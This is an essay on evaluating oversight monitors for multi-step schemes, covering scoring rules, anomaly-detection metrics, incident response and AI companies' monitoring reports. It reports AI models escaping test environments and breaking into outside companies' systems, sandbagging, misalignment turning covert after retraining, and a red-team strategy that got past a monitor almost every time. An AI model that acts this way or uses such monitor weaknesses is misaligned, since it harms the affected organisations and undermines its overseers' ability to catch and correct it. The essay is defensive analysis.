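Only the first term depends on what the auditor reports, and it is zero when p equals q. Overstating or understating the probability therefore adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty.

The score also rewards skill. Brier gives ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

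Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural scores are not proper. Suppose an auditor earns points equal to the probability they gave to the true outcome. An auditor who believes there is a 60% chance of theft would then expect 0.52 points for reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) but 0.60 for reporting 100%. The share of correct verdicts is proper but not strictly proper, because an auditor who is 60% sure expects the same score for reporting 99%.

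Even specialists can end up using an improper score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that a betting-style score used to compare earthquake forecasts is generally improper.

The other common proper score is the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is now the probability the auditor gave to what happened. An auditor who puts the probability of theft at 60% receives a penalty of 0.51 if there was a theft and 0.92 if there wasn't.

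The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events differently. Serafini and colleagues point out that, for an event with a probability below one half, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the clerk steals in one week out of 52, an auditor who always says that theft is impossible will beat one who says 4% every week. Under the logarithmic score, the first auditor gets an infinite penalty in the week of the theft. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, counts this as a drawback, because a forecaster's total may never recover from one confident mistake. A firm could cap the penalty at 6.9 by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

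Proper scores, which reward honest forecasts, can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models that predicted the number of earthquakes in each of 8,993 areas of Italy, nearly all of which had none in any given week. A different model came first on each of two proper scores for counts.

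The disagreement arises because some people act on a slight suspicion and others only when nearly certain. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score is in effect an average over all these decision-makers. The Brier score weights them equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those who act at very low or very high probabilities. With a £200 investigation and a £30,000 theft, the clerk's firm should investigate at any probability above about 0.7%. The logarithmic score gives that threshold about 38 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%, so it seems the better choice for rare and costly schemes.

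### Splitting the logarithmic score in two

The logarithmic score can cover the theft and its footprint together. Suppose a monitor gives a probability of 0.6 that a theft is under way and, if there is one, a probability of 0.1 that its footprint is exactly the eight records that the clerk created. The monitor has then given what actually happened a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the loss splits into two parts:

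−ln(0.06) = −ln(0.6) − ln(0.1) = 0.51 + 2.30 = 2.81.

The first part of the loss scores the detector on whether a theft occurred, and the second on the theft's footprint. If no theft had occurred, there would be no footprint to find, and the loss would be −ln(0.4), or 0.92.

A second monitor might have the same total for the opposite reason:

| | Probability of a theft | Probability of the true footprint, if there is a theft | Existence loss | Footprint loss | Total |
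|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 2.81 |
| Second monitor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 2.81 |

The first monitor is better at raising the alarm, and the second would be more useful to an investigator who already knew about the theft from a tip. A firm that saw only the totals would think the two were equally good at both tasks. It might also try to improve the wrong skill, for example by training the first monitor further to recognise thefts when its main weakness is finding the records.

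Earthquake researchers have met a similar problem. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains that a model that predicts too many earthquakes may trivially pass a test of its overall likelihood score. The researchers therefore added a version of the test that takes the number of earthquakes as given and judges only the forecast of their locations and sizes. A separate test assessed the predicted number.

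*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) illustrates the exact split with the example of predicting a continent and then a country within it, which should earn the same total score as predicting the country directly. The paper proves that, among strictly proper scores that depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, only the logarithmic score has this property, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the forecast.

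The Brier score fails in their example because the total penalty depends on how the tester divides up the questions. The example has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which we can read as no theft, a theft through one supplier, and a theft through another. If the second outcome occurs, the Brier penalty over all three outcomes is 0.78. The total is slightly higher, at 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, if the tester first scores whether a theft occurred and then which supplier it went through.

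The firm should average the two parts separately. In a year with one theft, it has 52 existence losses but only one footprint loss, so it will learn much less about how well the monitor finds records. To calculate the footprint loss, the firm also needs to know the true footprint, which may never be certain after a real theft.

### What should count as one case?

A tester first has to decide what to count. Scoring by action, which seems the most natural choice for a monitor that reads individual records, can favour a monitor that never flags anything. In the week of the theft, such a monitor is wrong about eight of 10,000 records and right about the other 99.92%. The clerk's usual monitor misses an average of 6.4 guilty steps and raises ten false alerts, so it makes about 16 mistakes, twice as many.

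Proper scores help only if the monitor reports probabilities instead of plain flags. In that week, a flagged record has about a 14% chance of being guilty and an unflagged one about 0.06%. The table gives total penalties for all 10,000 records:

| What the monitor reports | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every record | 8.0 | Infinite |
| 0.08%, the base rate, for every record | 8.0 | 65 |
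| 100% for flagged records and 0% for the rest | 16.4 | Infinite |
| 14% for flagged records and 0.06% for the rest | 7.8 | 58 |

Under the Brier score, the monitor with honest probabilities beats the silent one by only about 3%. A developer comparing the two on a small test could easily miss that difference, even though the first monitor catches something in 83% of thefts and the silent one never catches anything.

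Scoring by scheme fixes this, because the silent monitor catches no thefts. But now a monitor that flags every record gets a perfect score. We would like to subtract something for false alarms, but there is no natural way to count the innocent schemes that a monitor correctly ignored. A tester therefore needs another unit, such as a person or a period of time, for the cases in which nothing was wrong. With one alert enough to raise suspicion, the clerk's monitor has very different results for each unit:

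| Unit | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 20% | 0.1% |
| Scheme | 83% | Undefined |
| Employee, over one week | 85% | 9.5% |
| Whole firm, over one week | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Every row uses the same alerts. Recall is slightly higher for employees than for schemes because an alert on one of the clerk's honest records also points to the right person.

Each unit suits a different response. A firm that wants to reverse payments needs the right actions, while one that wants to interview a suspect needs the right employee. Time windows help a firm decide when to freeze all payments, but weekly windows would split a theft that runs from Thursday to the next Tuesday, leaving fewer guilty steps in each. Scoring by person also splits the theft if two employees share the work. For AI agents, it isn't clear what should count as a person, since it could be a session, a user's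 account or every copy of the same model.

### Four ways to give partial credit

A tester who scores by scheme must still decide how to score an incomplete answer. The table gives several possible scores for three reports on the clerk's theft. In the last column, the supplier's registration is worth half the credit and the other seven steps share the rest.

| Records in the report | Any hit | Complete recovery | Share of steps found | F1 | Weighted by importance |
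|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registration only | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The other seven steps | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| All 100 of the clerk's records | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Giving full credit for any hit makes sense if a single correct record is enough to start an investigation. But a monitor can easily get a hit by flagging many records. One that picked 1,000 records at random would hit at least one of the eight steps 57% of the time. Attack detection precision (ADP) limits the reward for flagging widely by also counting precision, but it still gives no extra credit for finding the other seven steps.

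Giving credit only for complete recovery has the opposite problem. The report with seven of the eight steps scores the same as an empty one, although it would save an investigator nearly all the work. Also, if almost every monitor scores zero, developers can't tell which changes improve theirs.

Half credit is a common compromise, but scorers have to decide what counts as half. It could be four of the eight steps, half the stolen money, or a description that gets the fault right but the remedy wrong. The amount of credit is just as arbitrary. In the sabotage audits, people scored 22% when partial identifications earned half credit, but they would have scored 17% if those had earned none and 26% if they had earned full credit.

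Weighting steps by importance seems fairer, since the registration is the record most likely to lead to the supplier's owner. But someone whose main concern is getting the money back would give most of the weight to the three payments. Both choices are reasonable, and they can rank the same two reports differently, so a tester who uses weights should fix them before seeing any results. A weighted score still needs a deduction for innocent records, because the report with all 100 records gets full marks in the last column.

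The footprint part of the logarithmic score avoids some of these choices, because it measures how far the auditor has narrowed down the possibilities. The table assumes that there was a theft and that the auditor considers all the remaining footprints equally likely:

| What the auditor knows | Possible footprints | Footprint loss |
|---|---|---|
| The theft consists of eight of the 10,000 records | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 63 |
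| All eight are among the clerk's 100 records | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 26 |
| Seven of the eight, and that the last is among the clerk's other 93 | 93 | 4.5 |
| All eight | 1 | 0 |

On this scale, the first monitor's loss of 2.30 is very good, since it is equivalent to having only ten possible footprints left.

However, Gneiting and Raftery note that the logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed close to the right answer but not exactly on it. For example, an auditor who is 90% sure of a footprint with seven correct records and one wrong one gets the same score as an auditor who is 90% sure of eight innocent records, provided that both gave the true footprint the same probability.

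Asking for a separate probability for each record largely solves this. As Greenberg explains, adding up the logarithmic scores of separate predictions gives the score for the whole combination, if the forecaster treats them as independent. Suppose two auditors know the clerk is the culprit. One gives 90% to seven of the eight guilty records and 1% to each of the clerk's other 93, for a total loss of about 6. The other gives 90% to seven innocent records and 1% to the rest, for a loss of about 54. The near miss now scores far better. But the score still weights every step equally, so leaving out the registration is penalized no more than leaving out the third invoice.

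### The point-adjustment dispute

Researchers in time-series anomaly detection have already tried giving full credit for a single hit. They build programs that monitor a stream of measurements, such as sensor readings from a water-treatment plant, and flag moments when something seems wrong. A fault may last for hundreds or thousands of moments. In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, a rule that gives a program credit for a whole abnormal stretch if it flags at least one moment in it. They reasoned that one alert during a fault is enough for an engineer to act on.

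The rule became standard, and it can change a score a lot. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tried the rule on suspicion scores that they had drawn at random. They compared these with seven published detectors on five standard datasets, using the threshold that gave each method its best F1:

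| Dataset | Random scores, unadjusted | Random scores, adjusted | Best published detector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |

With point adjustment, random numbers beat every published detector on four of the five datasets.

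The formula for catching at least one of the clerk's steps, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, explains this, with a much larger n. If a recording of 20,000 moments contains one abnormal stretch of 1,000, a program that flags 0.5% of moments at random will flag about five in the stretch and 95 elsewhere, for an F1 of about 0.01. But it has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one moment in the stretch. If it does, point adjustment credits it with all 1,000 and still counts only 95 false alarms, which raises its F1 to 0.95. If the stretch were only 90 moments long, about the average in the server data, the chance of a hit would be 36%. Kim and colleagues give the short stretches as one reason why random scores did less well there.

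Long stretches can also hide false alarms. In an example from *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a detector that finds one long anomaly has a precision of 0.8 despite raising two false alarms. If each alarm counted once, its precision would be one third, since only one of its three alarms is correct.

Kim and colleagues wanted to keep some adjustment, because some moments inside a labelled fault look normal and plain F1 may underrate a detector that misses them. They proposed giving credit for the whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it, and averaging the results over all values of K. On the SWaT data, a trained detector scored 0.88 by this measure and random scores got 0.41. They also recommended comparing every new detector with an untrained one. Without point adjustment, most of the published detectors they tested did no better than an untrained detector.

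Other researchers still accepted that one alert may be enough but counted false alarms differently. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score for such cases, which combines the share of anomalies found (recall) with the precision on individual moments. The random program above would then have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%, for an F1 of about 0.10 instead of 0.95.

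Range-based measures, which Tatbul and colleagues proposed in 2018, compare whole stretches instead of single moments. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) explains that their recall gives some credit for finding an anomaly at all and also considers how much of it the detector covered. The survey describes a later "time-aware" measure that likewise averages a score for detection and a score for the portion found, with a weight on each. The tester still has to decide how much credit to give a partial answer. Under a simple version of this measure, a monitor that found two of the clerk's eight steps would score 0.63 with equal weights, but only 0.40 if detection had a weight of 0.2.

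### What recent work recommends

No replacement is generally accepted. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) listed nine properties that a good measure should have, such as giving a better score when a detector finds one more anomaly or raises an alarm earlier. None of the 37 existing measures they checked had all nine, so they designed two new ones, LARM and ALARM, with adjustable settings for different applications.

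One of Wagner and colleagues' nine properties would be a mistake for multi-step schemes. They want a lower score for a detector that raises a second alarm on the same anomaly, since an engineer who already knows about a fault gains nothing from another alarm. But a second alert on a different step of the clerk's theft lets a reviewer link the two steps. A measure for schemes should penalise repeated alerts on the same step and reward alerts on new ones.

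*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether a detector that outputs random scores could still rate well under the measures that replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 recordings with one anomaly each, and counted a random detector as successful if it reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. Given one attempt, a random detector succeeded on at most 11% of recordings under any of the new measures. But researchers often run a program several times and report the best result. When Lyu took the best of 41 random attempts, the success rate rose to 98% for the popular measure affiliation F1 and to 60% or more for measures based on the AUROC. It stayed below 10% for measures based on precision and recall.

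The AUROC is vulnerable when a recording has only one anomaly. Random scores then have an average AUROC of 0.5, but it varies widely, so the best of many attempts can be high. Their average precision stays close to the base rate, so a high result by luck is unlikely. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to report a single run or say how many they tried. The same advice seems sensible for tests of scheme detection, which often include few attacks. On one of the other datasets, though, a precision-based measure was also vulnerable to many attempts.

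Another remedy is to subtract what luck alone would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this to measures that accept alarms near an anomaly, because a wider margin raises the score even if the detector is no better at locating anything. The general formula is

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (perfect score − expected random score).

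This adjustment works well for "any hit" scoring in the clerk's case. A random monitor with 1,000 alerts hits a step in 57% of thefts, which is the rate expected by chance, so its adjusted score is zero. The clerk's monitor raises about 12 alerts, and 12 random alerts would hit a step about 1% of the time, so its score stays at about 0.83.

Applying a similar correction to probabilities is riskier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which use the same kind of formula to compare a forecaster with a simple reference forecast, are generally improper even when the original score is proper. For the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting one's beliefs becomes negligible over many forecasts, but a test with only a few schemes may include too few forecasts for that. Publishing the original score next to the reference forecast's score is safer.

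## Which measure should oversight optimise?

The best measure depends on what the defender can do after an alert. If one correct alert lets the clerk's firm stop the theft before any money leaves, the firm gains little by finding the other seven steps. But if the firm can recover only the payments it has identified, a single alert helps much less.

### Two detectors

Suppose a scheme has eight equally harmful steps and does 100 units of harm altogether. Detector A notices 90% of such schemes but finds only one of the eight steps. Detector B notices only 60% but finds seven. The table gives the average harm per scheme that remains after the defender has responded:

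| What the defender does after an alarm | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents all the harm | 10 | 40 |
| Undoes only the steps the detector found | 88.75 | 47.5 |

If an alarm stops the whole scheme, only the share of schemes noticed matters. If the defender can undo only what the detector found, A saves an average of 11.25 units per scheme (12.5 units in 90% of schemes), while B saves an average of 52.5 (87.5 units in 60% of schemes).

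The defender may not have to choose between them. If A raises the alarms and investigators then find seven of the eight steps, as B would have, the defender saves 87.5 units in 90% of schemes. The expected loss falls to 21.25 units, less than half the loss with B alone.

In most real cases an alarm prevents some of the harm and investigators have to undo the rest. If d is the chance of noticing the scheme, s is the share of harm that the alarm itself prevents, and r is the share of the remaining harm that investigators undo, the expected loss is

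100 × (1 − d × (s + (1 − s) × r)).

A is better than B if s, the share of the harm that an alarm alone prevents, is above about 0.58, and worse if s is below that.

The formula can also help a defender decide what to improve. Suppose the defender has only A, and an alarm prevents nothing by itself. Noticing every scheme instead of 90% would save another 1.25 units per scheme, but finding a second step in each would save another 11.25.

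The figure of 21.25 depends above all on assuming that investigators reconstruct the schemes A flags as well as B reconstructs the schemes it flags. They may not, because the extra schemes that A detects are probably harder. B might find seven steps out of eight only because the schemes it detects are those that leave good records. If A detects every scheme that B does, plus another 30 in every 100, and investigators never get beyond the flagged step in those 30, the expected loss is 43.75, only slightly better than B alone. The sabotage audits by Shenoy and colleagues give some reason for this worry, since all five auditors of one project found the same major fault and then missed nearly everything else.

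### What the calculation leaves out

False alarms cost money too. Combining A with good investigators saves 26.25 more units per scheme than B alone. If each false alarm costs 0.1 units to investigate, that advantage disappears once A raises about 262 more false alarms per scheme than B. Rarer schemes mean more false alarms per scheme, so B may become the better choice even if neither detector changes.

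Delay can also reverse the ranking. The loss of 10 units is correct only if A's alarm comes before any harm. If each alarm stops only later steps, and A's comes after the sixth step and B's after the second, A's loss is 77.5 units and B's is 55.

Some steps may also matter more than others. Suppose the supplier's registration accounts for half the harm, because undoing it exposes the owner and lets the firm recover half the money. If A finds only that step and B finds all the others, A's loss is 55 and B's is 70, even though B finds seven times as many steps.

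Sometimes the defender can avoid a detailed investigation by undoing everything. If A's alarm points to the right clerk, the firm could reverse all 100 of the clerk's records for the week and redo the 92 honest ones. Redoing them at 0.1 units each would cost 9.2 units, and the expected loss would be about 18, lower than the 21.25 from a good investigation. This works only for actions the firm can reverse. Undoing a week of one clerk's paperwork is also much cheaper than undoing a year of an AI agent's code that other people have since built on.

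Deterrence favours A. Suppose a thief stands to gain £30,000 and regards getting caught as being as bad as losing £15,000. The thief expects to lose £10,500 against A but gain £3,000 against B. Deterrence requires the firm to identify the thief, but not to find every step. It is less clear whether the prospect of getting caught would deter an AI model. But catching a model once has another benefit, because its developer may learn something about every other copy. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for monitoring agents after they have acted, since catching a misaligned action helps to reduce future risk.

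The calculation also leaves out the harm done by blaming the wrong person or correcting the wrong fault. The firm can hold a payment on fairly weak evidence, since it can release the money the next day. But before it accuses the clerk, it needs to know who owns the supplier and whether the clerk knew.

The same applies to retraining an AI model. In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems, Anthropic found that the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents known by then to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The network connection and the models' reasoning needed separate fixes, because retraining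 changes only the models.

Retraining can also destroy evidence. Anthropic points out that training penalises much overt misalignment, so any misaligned behaviour that remains is more likely to be careful or covert. If a developer finds one step of a scheme and trains the model not to repeat it, the monitor may raise fewer alerts while the aim behind that step is unchanged.

### Acting at once or finding the whole scheme first

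People who respond to computer intrusions regularly have to decide whether to act on the first part of an attack they confirm. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the American standards agency NIST, tells them to balance quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems, and advises consulting the legal department before letting an attacker continue under observation.

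The case for waiting is that removing only part of an intruder's access may not keep them out. The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for other federal agencies, explain that intruders often have several ways back into a network and "can hop back into 'clean' areas" if defenders leave any of them open. Some intruders also watch how defenders respond and change their methods, so closing one entrance could warn the intruder and make the others harder to find.

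The choice depends on how much harm each option is likely to allow. In an invented example, a firm knows that an intruder is using one stolen account. The firm would need ten days to find every other way in, and the intruder does 2 units of harm a day, so waiting allows 20 units of harm. If the firm closes the account now, there is a 50% chance that the intruder has another way in and, having been warned, does 60 units of harm before the firm finds it. Closing the account now therefore leads to 30 units of harm on average, so waiting is better. If the intruder were doing more than 3 units of harm a day, closing the account immediately would be better.

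The firm may do better than either option if it can limit the account's access without alerting the intruder. If this cuts the harm to 0.5 units a day, the total harm over the ten-day investigation will be only 5 units.

CISA makes a similar distinction between containment, which stops an intrusion from spreading, and eradication, which removes the intruder completely. Containment can begin with short-term measures such as isolating affected computers, blocking access and changing passwords. Defenders should move to eradication only after they have accounted for every means of persistent access, contained the activity and collected the evidence. The first confirmed piece of an attack can therefore justify containment, but defenders need something much closer to a reconstruction of the whole attack before they begin eradication.

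Containment shouldn't destroy records that investigators will need. CISA recommends copying the contents of affected computers as evidence. If defenders find new signs of the intruder, they should reassess how far the intrusion extends. They should also keep watching after removing the intruder, in case the intruder comes back.

CISA counts containment as successful when no new signs of compromise appear. This is a sensible working rule but a poor measure of performance, because a team that searches less thoroughly will see fewer signs. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets without the organisation knowing. CISA suggests an independent test or review at the recovery stage, which would help distinguish a successful response from a careless one.

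Failing to find the whole scheme can be expensive even when the defender removes the intruder. Nelson and colleagues say that if a highly sophisticated intruder has not revealed all their methods, the defender may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system. A better reconstruction would let the defender replace less. This is expert advice and does not measure how often intruders return after a partial removal, so each organisation still has to estimate the probabilities in a calculation like the one above.

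The case for containing harm immediately is usually stronger for AI agents, because an agent can do a great deal in an hour and a developer can often pause it and keep its records without losing much. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as halting an infected program. A similar system could suspend an agent's permissions on a serious alert and leave people to work out what happened. But if the same model is running in thousands of other sessions, pausing one may do very little to contain the harm.

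Wider pauses disrupt more work. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for weeks and kept some closed until staff had reviewed them by hand. That much disruption is reasonable after several confirmed break-ins but hard to justify for one odd action.

Anthropic's search for those break-ins also had to trade completeness for speed. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic published its first three incidents nine days later. It later explained that wanting to disclose quickly was one reason it relied on an AI agent for that first search, which missed the fourth incident.

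Publishing early seems to have been the right choice. Three organisations learned of the break-ins sooner, and Anthropic kept searching. The fourth incident had happened in January, so a slower first search would not have prevented it. But if Anthropic had treated the first search as complete, the fourth organisation might never have found out.

### What AI companies count as detection

A claim that monitors would detect sabotage could refer to a single action, a work session or a whole campaign. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses several units. A completion is one response from the model, while a conversation or transcript can contain many. The table gives some of the results:

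| What the monitor examined | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning | Completion | Flagged 72% |
| Test conversations selected for stealthiness | Conversation | Flagged 96% |
| Attacks by a METR tester | Strategy | 7.5 of 10 strategies largely failed to get past it |
| Attacks from an internal exercise | Transcript | Flagged 5 of 5 |

The first two results come from a monitor that reads only the model's responses, and the other two from one that also reads the prompts. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but scoring whole conversations instead of single completions could by itself explain much of the gap between 72% and 96%. If a conversation contained three harmful completions and the monitor independently flagged each with probability 0.72, it would flag at least one 98% of the time.

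Anthropic concludes that its monitors probably flag a high share of individual transcripts for most kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, except strategic sandbagging. Its overall case also relies on the expectation that an attacking model would give the monitors more than one chance to catch it. Similarly, Anthropic thinks that if a complicated plan spread to hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. Both arguments rely on catching a campaign at least once, but the test results in the table count smaller units.

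The August report has separate arguments for reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from each is likely to be mitigated, at least when it comes from the company's own use of its models and from misalignment that is already known or appears only in particular contexts. The division makes sense because the value of an alarm differs between them. A late alarm about a reversible threat can still be useful if investigators find out what to reverse, but an alarm about an irreversible threat has to come in time to prevent the harm.

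The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases the argument on reversible threats as a claim that a model would have to think about an attack so much that monitors would catch it at least once. Thezvi doubts that dangerous misbehaviour would look clearly different from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates, and points out that Anthropic failed to notice the summer's break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This is a fair objection to relying on any-hit arguments, though the break-ins happened during evaluations, and the April report says that the main monitoring system does not cover most evaluations.

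Anthropic has published much less about recovery. In April, it said it expected investigators to reverse the consequences of a harmful action, look for similar actions and reverse those too. It had not evaluated these investigations, and thought they might miss subtle misalignment when there was no unambiguous evidence. It also said it was less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. That is a sensible way to allocate staff, but a single step of a multi-step attack could easily look like such a failure.

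The search of 481 million transcripts provides a little evidence about recovery. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about when it ran the search, but with only four cases the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 40%. The result also counts whole incidents, so it doesn't measure what share of the harmful actions within each incident the search recovered.

OpenAI's best-known result, on cases that employees had also flagged, is a count of transcripts too. For the incident with the outside chatbot, Rein quotes times. If the monitor had raised the alarm within one minute instead of 15, the whole response would have been only about 8% shorter, because most of the delay came after the alarm.

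Without figures for recovery, a high detection rate is a poor guide to how much harm the developer could undo. If monitors notice 90% of schemes and an alarm prevents no harm by itself, the expected loss is 88.75 units when investigators find one step in eight and 10 when they find every step. GovAI's four recommended figures cover the path from monitoring to escalation and the time to detection, but not recovery. A useful fifth would be the share of a planted scheme's steps that investigators find after the alarm.

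### Comparing the measures

Five measures could guide the design of an oversight system. Each is useful for a different decision, and each can improve without any improvement in protection:

| Measure | Best use | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Any-hit rate at a fixed false-alarm budget | Choosing a monitor to raise the first alarm | Test it on unusually long schemes |
| Worst-case detection over ways of dividing the harm | Defending against someone who adapts to the monitor | Leave the hardest divisions out of the test |
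| Recovery given an alarm | Choosing investigators and their tools | Raise alarms only on easy schemes |
| Time to detection | Limiting harm that grows or is irreversible | Leave missed schemes out of the average |
| Expected loss | Comparing whole systems | Choose convenient assumptions about harm and response |

The any-hit rate is a good measure for the first stage, because one correct alert can start an investigation. But it rises with the length of the scheme. A monitor that flags each step independently with probability 0.05 will catch at least one step in 34% of eight-step schemes and 87% of forty-step schemes. Testers should therefore report the result for each length of scheme. They should also set the budget in hours of investigation, because if it only limits the number of alerts, a developer could put a hundred records into each one.

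Worst-case detection, which IAEA inspectors already use, is the better measure when attackers can choose how to divide the harm. Suppose one monitor detects 60% of attacks regardless of how the harm is divided. Another detects 95% of attacks with a few large steps, 90% of those with a moderate number, and 50% of those with many small steps. The second monitor is probably better against an attacker who doesn't know its weakness, but the first is better against one who does, because that attacker can choose many small steps.

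Attackers can vary more than how they divide the harm. Although 7.5 of the METR tester's ten strategies largely failed against Anthropic's newer monitor, the monitor caught about 0% of attacks that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview would usually not exploit such weaknesses if it attacked, but acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on attackers not knowing about them. A worst-case catch rate of zero is an important warning, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two monitors that both score zero. To choose, the defender also needs to know how each performs against less capable attacks.

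Recovery given an alarm is the right measure for investigators, provided that everyone investigates the same alarms. Otherwise, a system can improve its score by raising fewer alarms. Out of 100 schemes, B raises alarms on 60 and finds 88% of their steps. If B raised alarms only on the 20 easiest and found every step in those, its recovery would rise to 100%. But if the defender can undo only what B finds, the expected loss would rise from 47.5 to 80.

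Average time to detection has the same weakness. Suppose a monitor catches half of all schemes after one day and another quarter after 29 days, and misses the rest. Its average time for the schemes it catches is about ten days. If it stopped catching the schemes that take 29 days to detect, the average would fall to one day. A better measure would be the share of all schemes, including missed ones, that the monitor catches within a day, a week and a month of the first step. Where harm continues after an alarm, the measure should use time to containment instead of time to detection.

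Expected loss is the best overall target because it includes the consequences of both detection and recovery, and a defender can add the losses from false alarms and delay. Proper scoring rules can reward a monitor for accurate probabilities, but the defender still has to decide what to do at each probability. Expected loss does require estimates of things nobody knows well, such as how much harm a scheme would do and how much of that harm an alarm would prevent.

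Those estimates can determine which detector has the lower expected loss. If an alarm prevents 70% of the harm, A's expected loss is about 34 and B's is 42. If it prevents 40%, A's is about 57 and B's is 45. A company could therefore choose the assumption that favours the detector it prefers. To guard against this, it should publish its estimates, with a range for each, and let outsiders check them. For its August report, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing.

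If we ignore extra costs, combining A's alarms with investigators as good as B is at least as good as using either detector alone, whatever share of the harm an alarm prevents. The defender can therefore prefer the combination without knowing that share, but needs to test whether the investigators can still find most of a scheme when they start from one of A's alarms.
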